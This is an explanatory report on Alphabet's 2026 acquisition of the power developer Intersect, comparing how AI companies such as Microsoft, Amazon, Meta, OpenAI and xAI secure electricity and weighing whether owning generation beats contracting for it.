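# Alphabet's purchase of Intersect Power and how AI companies secure electricity

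## What Alphabet bought

Intersect is a US company that develops power plants and data center sites side by side. Alphabet, Google's parent company, completed its purchase of Intersect on March 10, 2026. The headline price was $4.75 billion in cash plus the assumption of debt, according to *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power* (2026), a notice from Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. Google is a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centers across many sites, and it also trains some of the most capable AI models. Hyperscalers have mostly bought electricity from utilities or, under long-term contracts, from power plant owners. With Intersect, Alphabet acquired a company that builds the plants. Economists call this vertical integration, meaning that a firm owns a stage of its own supply.

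### Power, energy and the wait for a connection

Power is the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer uses it. The usual units are the megawatt (MW) and the gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW. Energy is the amount produced or used over a period, in megawatt-hours (MWh) or gigawatt-hours (GWh). A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day. Developers usually describe a solar or wind plant by its maximum power and a battery by the energy it can hold, so the two figures for one site cannot be added together.

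Servers run day and night, but solar plants produce nothing after dark and wind farms produce little in calm weather. A company that wants to run a data center mainly on wind and solar therefore has to fill the gaps, which the industry calls firming. It can use batteries for gaps of a few hours, gas plants for longer ones, or power from the grid.

Connecting a new power plant to the grid often takes years. The developer enters an interconnection queue, the waiting list for the grid operator's studies and approval. The operator works out whether the existing lines and substations could carry the extra power under the most difficult conditions, which upgrades the plant would require and who should pay for them. When one project drops out, the operator may have to repeat the studies for others. Then somebody has to build the upgrades. Large new customers such as data centers face a similar process.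 PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., received 811 project proposals totaling 220 GW in the first cycle under its reformed rules, according to Power Magazine's *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center...*. Developers commonly abandon many of their proposals, but PJM still has to study them.

The grid can have spare capacity at some hours even when the queue is long. Latief (2026), in *Google firms power sector position after finalising $4.8bn Intersect deal*, cites a Duke University analysis in which 22 US regional power systems ran at 53% of capacity on average. The figure comes through Utilize, a coalition that Google helped to launch and that campaigns for fuller use of existing lines. However, operators plan for peak hours, and a data center that runs constantly adds to demand then too.

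Intersect co-locates power plants and data centers, building them on the same or adjoining land so that much of the electricity travels only a short distance.

### Intersect before the sale

Sheldon Kimber founded Intersect in 2016 as a conventional developer of solar plants and batteries. Such a company finds land, obtains permits and a grid connection, signs up buyers for the power and raises money for construction. According to Power Magazine, Intersect brought 2.2 GW of solar power and 2.4 GWh of battery storage into operation, a total investment of about $4 billion.

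Intersect changed direction in December 2024, when it formed a partnership with Google and TPG Rise Climate, the climate investment arm of the asset manager TPG. Intersect would build new clean power plants at a series of industrial parks, and Google, as the main tenant, would put data centers beside the plants and use their power. TPG Rise Climate and Google led a funding round of more than $800 million, joined by Climate Adaptive Infrastructure and Greenbelt Capital Partners. The partners hoped the partnership would lead to $20 billion of investment in renewable power infrastructure by the end of the decade.

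Google thus became a customer and minority shareholder of Intersect. In November 2025 the two companies announced their first joint site, in Haskell County, Texas. On December 22, Alphabet (2025) announced that it had agreed to buy Intersect. The deal closed fifteen months after the partnership began and about three months before the first joint power plant was due to start.

### What changed hands and what did not

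Alphabet said it was buying Intersect's staff along with the power plants and data center sites that Intersect had taken on through its partnership with Google. Intersect was already building some of these projects and still developing others, and together they came to "multiple gigawatts". Kimber stayed on as head of Intersect, which kept its name and operates separately from Google but works closely with the Google team that builds data centers.

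Alphabet gave no total for the "multiple gigawatts" and did not list the projects. A project in development may have only land and an application to the grid operator, with no equipment, so some of that capacity may never be built.

Intersect's operating plants in Texas and all of its California assets, whether operating or in development, went to a new company, IPX Power, rather than to Alphabet. IPX Power is an independent power producer, meaning it owns plants and sells their output to utilities and other customers. It started with 4.4 GW of solar and 8.8 GWh of storage, built or under construction. Its plants include Oberon, a solar and storage project in California, according to Solar Builder's *IPX Power launches as independent power producer following Intersect spinoff*. TPG Rise Climate holds the majority, and Climate Adaptive Infrastructure and Greenbelt are also investors, according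 to ESG Today's *Intersect Spins Off Green Energy Producer IPX Following Acquisition by Google*. IPX Power closed its own $800 million credit facility in August 2026, according to *IPX Power Secures Landmark $800M Corporate Credit Facility* (2026), from its law firm, Orrick.

It is less clear whether Google has a stake in IPX Power. Energy-Storage.news' *Google completes US$4.75 billion Intersect Power acquisition* lists Google among the shareholders that spun the business off, but at launch IPX Power named only the other three shareholders as its backers.

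The split is better explained by who the customer was than by whether a plant was finished. Alphabet took the sites where Google was to be the customer, and the plants that sold to everyone else went to IPX Power, so Alphabet did not take over any plant that was already supplying the public grid. Modern Power Systems describes the sale as one of Intersect's "digital power" business, with the "grid-tied" plants going to IPX Power. IPX Power also received plants still under construction, and Latief reports that it has a pipeline of future projects in Texas and California.

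### The price

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report that US listed companies file with the securities regulator, lists a purchase price of $5.868 billion, compared with the $4.75 billion in the announcement. Alphabet (2026) had published almost the same figures in preliminary form one quarter earlier.

| $ million | Preliminary (March 2026) | Final (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Property and equipment | 5,111 | 5,129 |
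| Goodwill | 2,170 | 2,174 |
| Debt | −1,214 | −1,214 |
| Other net liabilities | −205 | −221 |
| **Purchase price** | **5,862** | **5,868** |

Goodwill is the amount by which the price exceeds the value of the identifiable assets minus the debts that come with them. Alphabet attributes the goodwill in this purchase mainly to the benefits it expects from combining the businesses. The figure for other net liabilities already accounts for $410 million of cash that Intersect held.

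The final price is about $1.1 billion above the headline price. Alphabet says only that this is the price "after purchase price adjustments", which it does not itemize. The debt in the table is a similar amount, but it cannot explain the difference because Alphabet subtracts it before arriving at $5.868 billion. Alphabet therefore took on the debt in addition to paying that price. Modern Power Systems values the sale and the IPX Power spin-off together at $12 billion, so that figure does not show what Alphabet paid. Neither does the "$15 billion of assets in operation or under construction" that Intersect advertises. Intersect used the same figure in December 2025 and June 2026, although plants had moved to IPX Power in between.

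Property and equipment make up about 70% of the assets in the table, so Alphabet bought far more than a team and a set of plans. Most of this is presumably land, equipment and half-built projects, since the deal excluded Intersect's operating plants, but Alphabet gives no breakdown. Latitude Media wrote that Google took on Intersect's development capabilities and not its operating assets, which is right about the operating plants but leaves out this other property. The value of the team is part of the goodwill, because US accounting rules do not let a buyer record a workforce as a separate asset.

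Finishing the projects will cost more on top of the purchase price. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held on April 29, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi raised the forecast for that year's capital spending by $5 billion, to between $180 billion and $190 billion, to include investment related to Intersect. Alphabet reports acquisitions separately from capital spending, so the extra $5 billion is probably for construction rather than the purchase itself. The purchase was small by comparison, at around 3% of one year's capital spending.

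### Who controls Intersect

Alphabet classes Intersect as a "variable interest entity" (VIE), a term from the rules on when one company must consolidate another, or include it in its own accounts. Ordinarily, the company that holds most of the votes must do this. That test works badly for some entities, such as those with too little capital of their own to fund their activities without further support. The "primary beneficiary" must consolidate a VIE, regardless of who holds most of the votes. This is the party that directs the activities that most affect the entity's economic results and that also stands to bear significant losses or receive significant gains.

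Alphabet has concluded that it is the primary beneficiary of Intersect, but it does not explain why Intersect is a variable interest entity (VIE). A developer that depends on its owner for the money to complete its plants would fit the definition, so that may be the reason.

Alphabet also treats itself as the primary beneficiary of GFiber, an internet provider that it owns outright, so the classification does not imply that it owns only part of Intersect. Alphabet leaves a number of other renewable energy entities in which it holds an interest out of its consolidated accounts because, it says, it does not direct the activities that matter most to their results. Intersect has its own brand and chief executive, but Alphabet's accounting reflects its judgment that it does direct those activities at Intersect.

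### Quantum and Meitner

Google and Intersect have announced two joint sites, both in Texas. The first is the Quantum Clean Energy Project in Haskell County, about an hour's drive north of Abilene. Its two solar and battery facilities have a combined 640 MW of solar capacity and 1.3 GWh of storage. Google announced a data center there in November 2025, as part of a plan to invest $40 billion in Texas through 2027.

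A large US solar plant typically produces about a quarter of what it would if it ran at full power all year. At that rate, Quantum would average roughly 160 MW. When full, its battery could supply a data center with a steady 160 MW for about eight hours, which is not enough for a winter night, let alone a run of overcast days. A data center of that size would therefore need another source as well. Intersect lists only solar and storage at Quantum, so the other source is probably the grid, but the company has not described the site's grid connection or the data center's demand.

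The order of construction supports the same conclusion. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, presented the acquisition as a way to build generation "in lockstep with new data center load". But Intersect (2026) announced on June 4 that Quantum's solar and battery plant would begin operations that month, while the data center had only recently begun construction. Until the data center opens, the plant has to sell its power to somebody else or waste it.

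In the same announcement, Intersect launched the second site, the Meitner Energy Center in Gray and Roberts Counties, in the Texas Panhandle. It combines a Google data center with more than 1 GW of wind, solar and battery storage. Clean energy will meet most of the demand from the first day, with on-site gas generation meeting "a minority share." The data center will be air-cooled, so it will use water only for things like restrooms. Google is also setting up an 800-acre residential site in neighboring Wheeler County for up to 3,500 construction workers.

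The headline capacity combines batteries with wind and solar. Batteries generate nothing, so the generating capacity could be well below the total. Intersect did not give the capacity of the gas plant, and the promise of a minority share does not reveal it, because a site can run mostly on wind and sun and still have a gas plant as large as its whole demand. If a data center needs a constant 500 MW and gets 30% of its energy over the year from gas, the gas plant would produce 150 MW on average. On a still night with the batteries empty, it would have to produce all 500 MW, unless the grid could supply some of the power.

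How much power Meitner could draw from the grid is also unknown. Intersect says the dedicated plants will "help meet" the data center's demand while "reducing" the need for new supply on the local grid, which leaves open whether the site will still use some grid power. Power Magazine noted that Google did not disclose the data center's peak demand or opening date. Such gaps are common in Texas. *Where to find information about data centers in Texas* (Méndez, Goldenstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the public record on a project depends on whether its developer seeks tax breaks, whether it needs rezoning or special permits, and how it will get its power and water.

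## Owning, contracting and building next door

When a company announces that it has secured power for AI, it may have bought a power plant, signed a contract for a plant's output or built a data center next to one. Four questions help tell these deals apart.

- Who owns the plant? The owner decides how to run it and what to do with its output. A buyer under a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract for a plant's output, has only the rights in the contract.
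- Who bears the construction risk? Somebody loses money if a plant is late, goes over budget or never runs. Under an ordinary PPA the buyer pays only for what the plant delivers, so most of the loss falls on the owner. A buyer that pays in advance takes on some of it.
- Does the power arrive through the grid or behind the meter? Behind the meter, it goes straight from the plant to the customer, on the customer's side of the grid connection. In front of the meter, the plant feeds the public grid and the customer draws from the grid like anyone else.
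- Is the generation new? A contract with a plant that already serves the grid changes who has a claim on the output, but it adds nothing to the total supply. New generation is capacity that would not otherwise have existed.

Co-location doesn't determine any of these. A data center can be next to a power plant that someone else owns, that is forty years old and that sends all its power to the grid.

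### Microsoft and the Crane restart

In September 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year PPA with Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, for the output of Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania. Constellation had closed the 835 MW reactor in 2019 because it was not economically viable, and has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center. Utility Dive reported that Microsoft will buy the plant's energy, capacity and clean energy attributes. Capacity is a commitment to be available when the grid is short of power, and PJM pays for it separately. The attributes let Microsoft count the electricity as carbon-free. Constellation would not discuss its revenue from the deal, but Morgan Stanley analysts estimated the price at $98 per MWh, about twice the market price at the time.

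Constellation owns the reactor and is spending $1.6 billion to restart it. The federal government lent it $1 billion of that in November 2025. Constellation backs the loan with its full credit and balance sheet, according to the Department of Energy's *EDF Project* page on the restart, so taxpayers would lose money only if the whole company could not repay. Constellation therefore bears most of the construction risk.

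Constellation's *Request for Prospective, Limited Waiver* (2026), a filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes a "front-of-the-meter" contract under which Crane delivers its full output to the grid, with none going directly to a Microsoft building. Microsoft's data centers are spread across PJM's territory, and each still needs its own grid connection. The old reactor has supplied no power since 2019, so its return would add to the supply much as a new plant would.

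Connecting Crane to the grid has proved harder than restarting the reactor. PJM picked Crane in May 2025 as one of 51 projects for faster study, and Constellation moved its restart target from 2028 to 2027. That October, PJM published a study listing 70 grid upgrades that had to be complete before Crane could count on delivering its full output. Some are new high-voltage lines as far away as West Virginia, with completion dates as late as December 2030. The delay drew wide attention in March 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks regulator's help for 2027 plant restart*, a Constellation executive told Reuters that month that PJM expected some of the work to take until 2031.

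Constellation can restart the reactor before those upgrades are finished, but the plant would lack "full deliverability", meaning that it has met every condition for the right to put all of its power on the grid and sell all of its capacity. Until then, PJM would study each year how much Crane could deliver, which might be all or only part of its output. Constellation's chief executive, Joseph Dominguez, told investors in May that the dispute was about "getting full capacity credit for the asset" and that the plant would start sooner, according to Nuclear News' *FERC decision on Crane restart coming in June or July* (2026).

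Constellation gave FERC a less reassuring account, arguing that Crane's energy sales were at risk as well as its capacity payments. It also warned that running a nuclear unit below its rated output for long periods can cause vibration and wear. If Crane restarts in 2027, Microsoft could therefore receive much less than 835 MW for several years.

Constellation's solution was to move grid connection rights to Crane from its Eddystone plant near Philadelphia. Eddystone has two old oil and gas units of 380 MW each, which Constellation meant to retire in May 2025. The Department of Energy ordered the company to keep them running but not to count them as capacity, which left their 760 MW of connection rights unused. On June 1, 2026, FERC waived the rules blocking the transfer of those rights to Crane. Utility Dive reported that PJM's independent market monitor had objected.

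The waiver does not guarantee full delivery. FERC found only that the transfer could "potentially" let Crane operate fully before the end of 2030. The two plants are about 100 miles apart, so a megawatt of rights at Eddystone may support less than a megawatt at Crane. In its *Motion to Intervene and Comments* (2026), the grid operator PJM did not oppose the waiver, but told FERC that it had not reviewed Constellation's analysis and that PJM's own studies would decide the outcome.

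By late September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, had finished its environmental review and found no significant impact. Constellation said the project was ahead of schedule for 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The company has asked the NRC for permission to operate until 2034, when the old license would have expired, and plans to seek an extension to 2054. Without the extension, the license would run out about seven years into Microsoft's 20-year contract.

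No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (October 2026). The Palisades plant in Michigan is the closest to doing so, but its owner paused fuel loading after a fuel assembly tilted out of position.

### Amazon and Susquehanna

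In March 2024, Talen Energy, the majority owner of the 2.5 GW Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, sold Amazon a data center campus beside the plant for $650 million. The deal included a contract for power but no share of the reactors.

An agreement among PJM, the local utility PPL and Talen's subsidiary already allowed the plant to supply 300 MW behind the meter to data centers on the site. In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to approve an increase to 480 MW. The utilities Exelon and AEP protested that the data center would use and benefit from the grid without paying for it, according to Energy Central's *FERC dumps PJM data center-nuclear plant co-location plan*. According to the law firm Pillsbury, supporters pointed out that PJM's own study had found that the extra 180 MW would not affect reliability.

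FERC rejected the agreement on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one, but did not rule out supplying data centers directly from nuclear plants. Anyone who wants a connection agreement with unusual terms must show why the standard terms will not work, and FERC held that PJM had not met this "high burden", according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2024). The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that FERC also suggested PJM propose rules for the whole region instead of settling such questions one plant at a time. *FERC rejects nuclear-powered expansion of Amazon data center* (Camacho, 2024) reported that the chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented and called the order a roadblock to "a new phase in the energy transition".

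In April 2025 FERC reconsidered the case and refused again, according to Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement* (2025). Talen's subsidiary challenged the decisions in a federal appeals court. FERC had blocked only the expansion, and the original 300 MW co-location arrangement stayed in force throughout.

Opponents often cite a figure of $140 million a year for the transmission costs that the arrangement could have shifted to other PJM customers. The figure was an upper limit from Exelon and AEP, but the Milken Institute's *The Deal Behind-the-Meter* gives it without saying whose estimate it is. The argument is that the cost of the lines is largely fixed, so other customers pay more when a large customer does not count as using them. Talen rejected the claim, arguing that a data center that takes no power from the grid imposes no such costs on it. FERC did not settle this dispute,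 because it based its decision on PJM's failure to justify the unusual terms.

Talen and Amazon then chose an arrangement that didn't need FERC approval. Under a contract they announced in June 2025, Talen will supply up to 1,920 MW, more than three-quarters of the plant's capacity, through 2042. Deliveries will increase to the full amount by 2032. Susquehanna will feed the grid, PPL will deliver the electricity and Talen will act as Amazon's retail supplier, according to POWER Magazine. Talen planned to move the existing 300 MW to the same arrangement during a refueling outage in spring 2026. Some of the power may go to other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania.

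Amazon thus ended up with four times as much power from the reactors as FERC had refused to let it take directly. In exchange, its campus became a grid customer and must pay delivery charges. The contract itself adds no generation, but the two companies also agreed to explore small reactors in Pennsylvania and to plan for additional supply.

### Running, upgraded and unbuilt reactors

Google's and Meta's nuclear deals range from reactors that have run for decades to designs that nobody has yet operated commercially. Companies tend to announce these deals as a single figure in gigawatts.

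Google's October 2024 agreement with Kairos Power covers only unbuilt reactors. Kairos is developing a small reactor cooled by molten salt, and the agreement is for up to 500 MW from a series of them by 2035. The first is Hermes 2, a 50 MW plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which Kairos will own and which has a target date of 2030. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, agreed in August 2025 to buy the electricity for its grid, which serves Google data centers in Tennessee and Alabama. Google will receive the clean energy attributes. TVA's chief executive, Don Moul, said that Google was helping to carry the cost and risk of a first-of-a-kind plant, which would otherwise fall on TVA's customers. The companies have not published how they divide that risk.

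Google has kept signing contracts since it bought Intersect. In October 2026 it agreed to a 20-year PPA with Constellation to support 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors in PJM's territory (Patel, 2026, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*). Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the deal at $4.3 billion. An uprate raises the output of an existing reactor, usually through better equipment, so the new generation comes from plants that already have a site, a workforce and a grid connection.

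Meta's contract for the Clinton reactor in Illinois is nearly the opposite of the Kairos agreement. Clinton already runs, Constellation owns it, and Meta will pay for its 1,121 MW of output for 20 years from June 2027. Only 30 MW of that comes from an uprate. The contract begins when a state subsidy expires, and Constellation had come close to shutting Clinton before Illinois introduced that subsidy. Meta can therefore argue that it is helping to keep the plant open, which is valuable if Clinton would otherwise close, although keeping it open doesn't add to the grid's current supply.

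In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with three more companies for up to 6.6 GW by 2035. The total breaks down as follows:

- 2,176 MW from two reactors in Ohio, Perry and Davis-Besse, that the power company Vistra already runs
- 433 MW of uprates at those two plants and at Vistra's Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania
- about 4,000 MW from reactors that do not exist yet, of which Oklo would build 1,200 MW in Ohio and TerraPower up to 2,800 MW

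A third of the 6.6 GW is therefore existing output and about 60% is unbuilt. Much of the unbuilt share is tentative, because 2,100 MW of it is rights to energy from up to six further TerraPower reactors. Meta is also helping to fund the development of TerraPower's first two units and paying Oklo in advance. This moves some of the construction risk onto Meta, although it will not own the plants.

Power companies have an interest in selling what they already produce. Dominguez called existing plants the "bedrock" of the early data economy because waiting for new ones would delay every data center, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). All but 30 MW of the roughly 920 MW that Constellation contracted that quarter came from existing generation. This is probably the fastest way to supply a given customer, but when existing plants serve new demand, the grid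 has to make up the difference from other sources.

### Stargate Abilene

Stargate is a data center program run by OpenAI and its partners. OpenAI trains some of the most capable AI models but rents most of its computing. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, there are several companies between OpenAI and the power supply.

Lancium, a developer of sites for large power users, owns the land. Crusoe, a data center company, developed the eight buildings, which belong to a joint venture between Crusoe and the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the buildings, fills them with Nvidia chips it pays for, and sells the computing to OpenAI. The campus was designed for about 1.2 GW. It takes power from the grid and from a gas plant of about 360 MW that Crusoe developed on the site.

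OpenAI has a contract with Oracle for computing but owns none of this infrastructure. Oracle pays for the electricity. Crusoe and its investors took on the construction risk, with Oracle's long lease assuring them of income.

OpenAI's lack of control over the site became clear when the plans changed. Oracle and OpenAI had discussed enlarging the campus to about 2 GW, but Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that they had dropped the idea. OpenAI said it had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere. It avoided paying for an expansion it no longer wanted, but later that month Crusoe announced a 900 MW development with its own power plant next to the existing campus for Microsoft, a competitor.

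### Was Alphabet first?

According to the Milken Institute, Alphabet is the first major technology company to buy a renewable energy "development platform", meaning a business that can develop one project after another. That is correct, but Alphabet was not the first to own its power supply. Apple bought a small hydroelectric project near its Oregon data centers in 2014.

Amazon's approach is closer to Alphabet's. Through a company called Oregon Solar 1, it bought Sunstone, the largest planned solar development in Oregon, at a bankruptcy auction. Amazon therefore owns the project and bears the risk of building it, as Alphabet does at its Texas sites. But Amazon bought one project, while Alphabet also bought the staff and pipeline to develop more.

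Meta gets power directly from $1.6 billion of dedicated, behind-the-meter gas plants beside its data centers in Ohio. The pipeline company Williams owns the plants and sells Meta the power under a long-term contract, although the Milken Institute lists the project among the moves toward "direct asset ownership".

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, falls somewhere in between. In 2024 it installed gas turbines without permits at its Colossus data center in Memphis, because the grid connection could supply only a fraction of the power it needed to start. It rented turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, and later took a 49.9% stake in a joint venture with Solaris that owns more of them. xAI has thus owned part of its generation since before the Intersect deal, but it acquired machines for its own sites and not a business that develops power plants.

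### The deals compared

The Milken Institute treats Intersect's sites as behind the meter, but the sites' use of grid power is undisclosed. In the table, "construction risk" means the risk of building, restarting or upgrading the plant.

| Deal | Plant owner | Construction risk | Delivery | New generation? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet and Intersect | Alphabet | Alphabet | On-site plants; grid share undisclosed | Yes | Purchase complete; two joint sites announced |
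| Microsoft and Constellation (Crane) | Constellation | Mainly Constellation | Grid | Yes, by restart | Restart due in second half of 2027; full delivery uncertain |
| Amazon and Talen (Susquehanna) | Talen, majority | None for existing output | Grid, replacing 300 MW behind the meter | No | Contract builds up to 1,920 MW by 2032 |
| Google and Kairos (Hermes 2) | Kairos | Shared; split undisclosed | Grid, through TVA | Yes | Not yet operating; target 2030 |
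| Google and Constellation | Constellation | Mainly Constellation | Grid | Yes, by uprates | Signed October 2026 |
| Meta and Constellation (Clinton) | Constellation | Little; 30 MW uprate | Grid | Almost none | Contract starts June 2027 |
| Meta and Vistra | Vistra | Vistra, for uprates | Grid | 433 of 2,609 MW | Reactors running; uprates to come |
| Meta with Oklo and TerraPower | Developers | Shared, through early funding | Grid | Yes | Not yet operating |
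| OpenAI and Oracle (Abilene) | Crusoe, for the gas plant | Crusoe and its investors | Grid and on-site gas | Gas plant only | Expansion went to Microsoft |
| Amazon (Sunstone) | Amazon | Amazon | Grid | Yes, if built | Project bought at auction |
| Meta and Williams (Ohio) | Williams | Mainly Williams | Behind the meter | Yes | Dedicated gas plants under contract |
| xAI (Memphis) | Solaris and xAI | Shared | Behind the meter, plus grid | Yes | Turbines in use since 2024 |

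## Does owning power beat contracting for it?

Alphabet bought a whole development company when it could have signed more contracts for power. The economic case for doing so has three premises:

- Delay costs an AI company more than expensive electricity does.
- Owning the supply shortens the delay in ways that a contract cannot.
- The time gained is worth more than the capital tied up and the flexibility lost.

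The case needs all three. The evidence is strongest on the cost of delay and weakest on what ownership adds.

### Delay against the price of electricity

A delay happens once, while a company that chooses expensive electricity pays for it for decades. It is therefore not obvious that speed should win. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, published a model in November that puts both costs on one scale. They compared four ways to power a data center at 4,317 locations across the continental US:

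- a grid connection
- an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup
- off-grid solar panels and batteries that supply alternating current (AC), the standard on the grid
- off-grid solar panels and batteries that supply direct current (DC)

Solar panels, batteries and computer chips all work on DC, so the DC design avoids the equipment and energy losses of converting to AC and back. It costs 18% less than the AC design on average.

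The usual way to compare power supplies is the levelized cost. This is the cost of building and running a supply over its life, divided by the energy it delivers, with later years discounted. Newkirk and colleagues used a discount rate of 7% a year and added the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits:

Lost computing = number of GPUs × idle hours × rental price per GPU-hour

Speed-adjusted cost per kWh = (construction + operation + lost computing) ÷ energy delivered

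A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing. The model values an hour of its time at $2.40, the rental price of an Nvidia H100. It uses this price as a minimum because a company that gets less value from a chip could rent it to somebody else. The assumed build times are two years for solar with batteries, four years for a gas plant, and two and a half to five years for a grid connection, depending on the state.

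The grid is generally the cheapest option before adjusting for speed. After the adjustment, DC solar is cheapest at 85% of locations and the grid at 15%. Gas is almost never cheapest, because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too. If gas plants take three years instead of four, DC solar is cheapest at 55% of locations, gas at 35% and the grid at 9%. For DC solar to match the grid, a GPU-hour must be worth a median of $1.61 across locations, well below the rental price.

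A worked example shows where the result comes from. A year's delay for 100,000 GPUs, at $2.40 an hour, forgoes about $2.1 billion. In the model, a data center of that size needs a power supply of about 131 MW. DC solar in West Texas costs $0.27 per kWh, while grid power around Houston costs $0.055. Running 131 MW constantly at the higher price adds about $250 million a year. Over a plant life of 25 years, discounted at 7%, the extra cost comes to about $2.9 billion. Solar therefore has to save about 1.4 years to pay for itself. The answer depends heavily on what the computing is worth:

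| Value of a GPU-hour | Computing lost per year of delay | Time that solar must save |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.9 billion | 3.3 years |
| $1.61 | $1.4 billion | 2.0 years |
| $2.40 | $2.1 billion | 1.4 years |
| $4.00 | $3.5 billion | 0.8 years |

These times are upper limits, because 131 MW is the peak demand the supply must be able to meet. The model's figures for lifetime savings imply an average demand of about 100 MW. At that average, solar would have to save just over a year if a GPU-hour is worth $2.40.

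This fits the model's finding that the grid is the better option in parts of Texas. In East Texas a grid connection takes about three years, so solar saves only one year. Solar power also probably costs more there than in the dry west of the state. Where a grid connection takes five years, solar saves three, which is worth several billion dollars more than the extra cost of the electricity.

Some of the model's assumptions favor solar. Nobody has yet shown that a complete DC system works at more than 100 MW, and some of the protective equipment is not yet on the market. With AC equipment, the West Texas price rises to $0.33 per kWh and the time that solar must save rises by more than a quarter. The grid delays come from the queue for power plants, for lack of a comparable record for large customers. But the model leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than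 it is. The 85% is a share of the map, not of the places where companies want to build.

The $2.1 billion value of lost computing may also overstate the harm from late power, because it is revenue, not profit. A company that knows its power will be late can order the chips later or install them elsewhere, and a hyperscaler with many sites can do this more easily than a company with one. Late power also causes no loss of revenue if the building is not ready, and at Quantum the power plant was finished long before the data center.

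### Off-grid and mixed sites

The modeled solar sites have no grid connection, gas plant or wind farm. Each must have enough panels and batteries to run the data center in 99% of the hours of a typical year, so a long cloudy spell determines its size. Newkirk and colleagues compared a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that receives about the same sunlight over the year. Power costs $0.21 per kWh at the Colorado site and $0.61 at the California site, because the California site's worst five days are much darker.

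A site with a mixed supply can avoid much of that expense. Meitner, Google's second site with Intersect, will combine solar with wind, batteries and gas, so it will need far fewer batteries to get through the worst week of the year. The model's cost for off-grid solar is therefore probably higher than what Alphabet will pay there.

*Energy Management for Renewable-Colocated Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Li, Tong and Mount, 2025) simulated a 100 MW data center in New York State with a 150 MW wind farm and a grid connection. Over one month, the wind farm supplied about 64% of the data center's electricity and exported its surplus. This cut the net electricity bill at wholesale prices from $3.82 million to $1.19 million. Financing and running the wind farm cost about $2.46 million a month, which left a net saving of $0.17 million. The net saving rose to $0.58 million when the data center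 moved 40% of its work, such as training models, to hours when power was cheap or the wind was blowing.

The simulation covers a single month, so it provides little evidence about a bad year. It does suggest that a mixed site can have on-site power without paying several times the grid price. However, the data center still needs a grid connection for the rest of its electricity, and it may have to wait in the same queue unless it can start running on its own plants and connect later.

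### What ownership adds to speed

The Newkirk model's results don't depend on who owns the plant. A contractor could install the same panels and batteries in the same two years and sell the power to the data center. Meta already has such an arrangement with Williams in Ohio. The model supports the case for fast on-site power, but the case for owning it needs a separate argument.

Contracting for power carries a risk that economists call hold-up. Suppose one company builds a power plant beside another company's data center, and neither has a grid connection. Before construction, each company can look for a different partner. Afterward, the plant has only one customer and the data center has only one supplier, so either owner can press the other for better terms. In the worked example, the data center's owner forgoes about $5.8 million a day when 100,000 GPUs sit idle, while the electricity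 to run them costs at most about $850,000 a day. A plant owner who found a reason to stop deliveries could in principle demand far more than the normal price. The data center's owner could also refuse to pay the full price, since the plant has no other customer.

A contract can forbid both, but it cannot cover every event over twenty years. Williamson (2009) argued in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that simple contracts usually work well when the assets are generic, meaning their owners could easily use them for other customers. Common ownership becomes more advantageous as buyer and seller come to depend on each other and as large, unexpected changes become more likely. A company that owns both sides can settle a dispute by management decision.

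AI data centers fit part of this description, because their owners change plans often and the stakes are high. But a grid connection makes both parties less dependent on each other, because the plant can sell to others and the data center can buy from others. Hold-up is therefore a strong reason to own an isolated plant and a weak reason to own one that feeds the grid, like Crane. How much protection Alphabet needed at its Texas sites depends on how much of their power comes from the grid, which has not been disclosed.

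Coal offers a useful comparison. Some utilities built power plants at the mouth of a mine, which saved on transport but tied the plant to one supplier. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), Joskow studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities and found that the two sides made longer commitments when their investments were more specific to each other. In later work on the mid-1980s, when coal prices fell, he found that suppliers and utilities generally kept to their contracts instead of breaking them or going to court. Long contracts often served the same purpose as ownership, even where the two sides depended on each other.

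Ownership and contracts may not have worked equally well. *Efficiency and Vertical Integration* (Kerkvliet, 1991) compared mine-mouth plants and found that integrated and non-integrated ones differed significantly in how efficiently they allocated inputs. Neither study measured how quickly anyone built a plant, so the coal evidence is more relevant to hold-up than to delay.

Analysts have made more direct claims about speed. Matthew Mazzucchi of the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, quoted by Good (2026) for S&P Global, said Intersect could remove the commitment and capital barriers that delay projects. He also said the purchase would let Google avoid the regulatory scrutiny that comes with buying from regulated utilities. Good added that companies that bring their own power avoid the interconnection queue. But these last two benefits come from having a separate supply, whoever owns it. Mazzucchi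 himself listed "buying, owning or partnering with" developers as ways to get projects built.

Google's own history with Intersect also weakens the claim. By the time the purchase closed, Intersect had nearly finished Quantum's power plant.

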